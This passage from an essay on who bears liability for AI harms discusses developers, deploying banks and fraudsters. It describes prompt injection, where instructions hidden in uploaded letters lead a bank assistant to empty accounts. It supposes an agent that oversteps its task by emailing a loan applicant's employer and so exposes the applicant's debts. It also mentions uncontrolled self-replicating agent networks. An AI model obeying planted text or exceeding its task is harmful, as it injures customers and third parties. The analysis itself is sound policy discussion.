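Suppose a model update makes the bank's assistant more likely to obey text hidden in uploaded files. The developer found the problem in testing but released the update without telling anyone. The developer should bear most of the loss, regardless of any cap in its contract, because it controlled the training, knew of the flaw, earned fees from all its customers and could have protected them all with one repair. The bank's share would grow if it had removed its refund limit, or if the developer had warned it and offered the older version. The bank's customers who uploaded ordinary letters did nothing wrong.

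The bank would be mainly responsible if it connected the assistant to mortgage payments without testing it, despite a clear warning from the developer. It chose how to use the assistant and could have avoided the harm by waiting. New York City seems to have been mainly responsible for its MyCity chatbot in the same way. According to *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), the chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. No one at City Hall had written that answer, but the city had offered the chatbot as a source of guidance on its rules. The city could have tested it on common legal questions first.

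When someone deliberately misuses a system, the person most to blame may not be the one who pays for the harm. A fraudster who hides an instruction in a letter deserves most of the blame, but the bank may never find them, or they may have spent the money. The bank should therefore compensate any customer whose account the fraudster emptied. It could then claim from the developer if the model lacked a defence that competent developers normally provide. Misuse does not fully excuse either company, because fraud against banks is predictable. But if the fraudster spent months defeating strong safeguards, perhaps neither company deserves blame.

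Responsibility is hardest to assign when nobody foresaw the agent's action. Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to get a missing document from a loan applicant. The agent finds the applicant's employer online and writes to ask for the document. The employer learns of the applicant's debts, and the applicant loses a promotion. By Thompson's standard, failing to predict this particular email may not be an excuse, because developers and deployers already know that agents sometimes overreach to finish a task. The bank could have allowed the agent to message only the applicant.

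If both firms had taken every reasonable precaution, the applicant would bear the whole loss under negligence law. This seems wrong, because the applicant gained nothing from the bank's use of an agent and could not have prevented the mistake. The bank should pay, since it chose to take the risk, benefits from it and can insure against it. On Kiener's argument, the bank and the developer would also owe the applicant an explanation, even if neither deserved blame. Once the developer hears of the case, it can warn other deployers and train the model not to repeat the mistake. If it does neither and a similar email is sent, that will be an ordinary case of negligence.

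Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard use an analogy with medieval animal law to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. Farrar reports that they compare a city's chatbot to a Pomeranian and an AI system that prioritises emergency patients to a pit bull, because both have owners who can pay for the harm they do. A freely copied model with modest risks is more like a fox. A dangerous network of agents that earns its own money and creates new agents would be a wolf. Its victims might have nobody to sue, so governments would have to act before release, by requiring developers to show that they can keep control and to contribute to a compensation fund in case they cannot.
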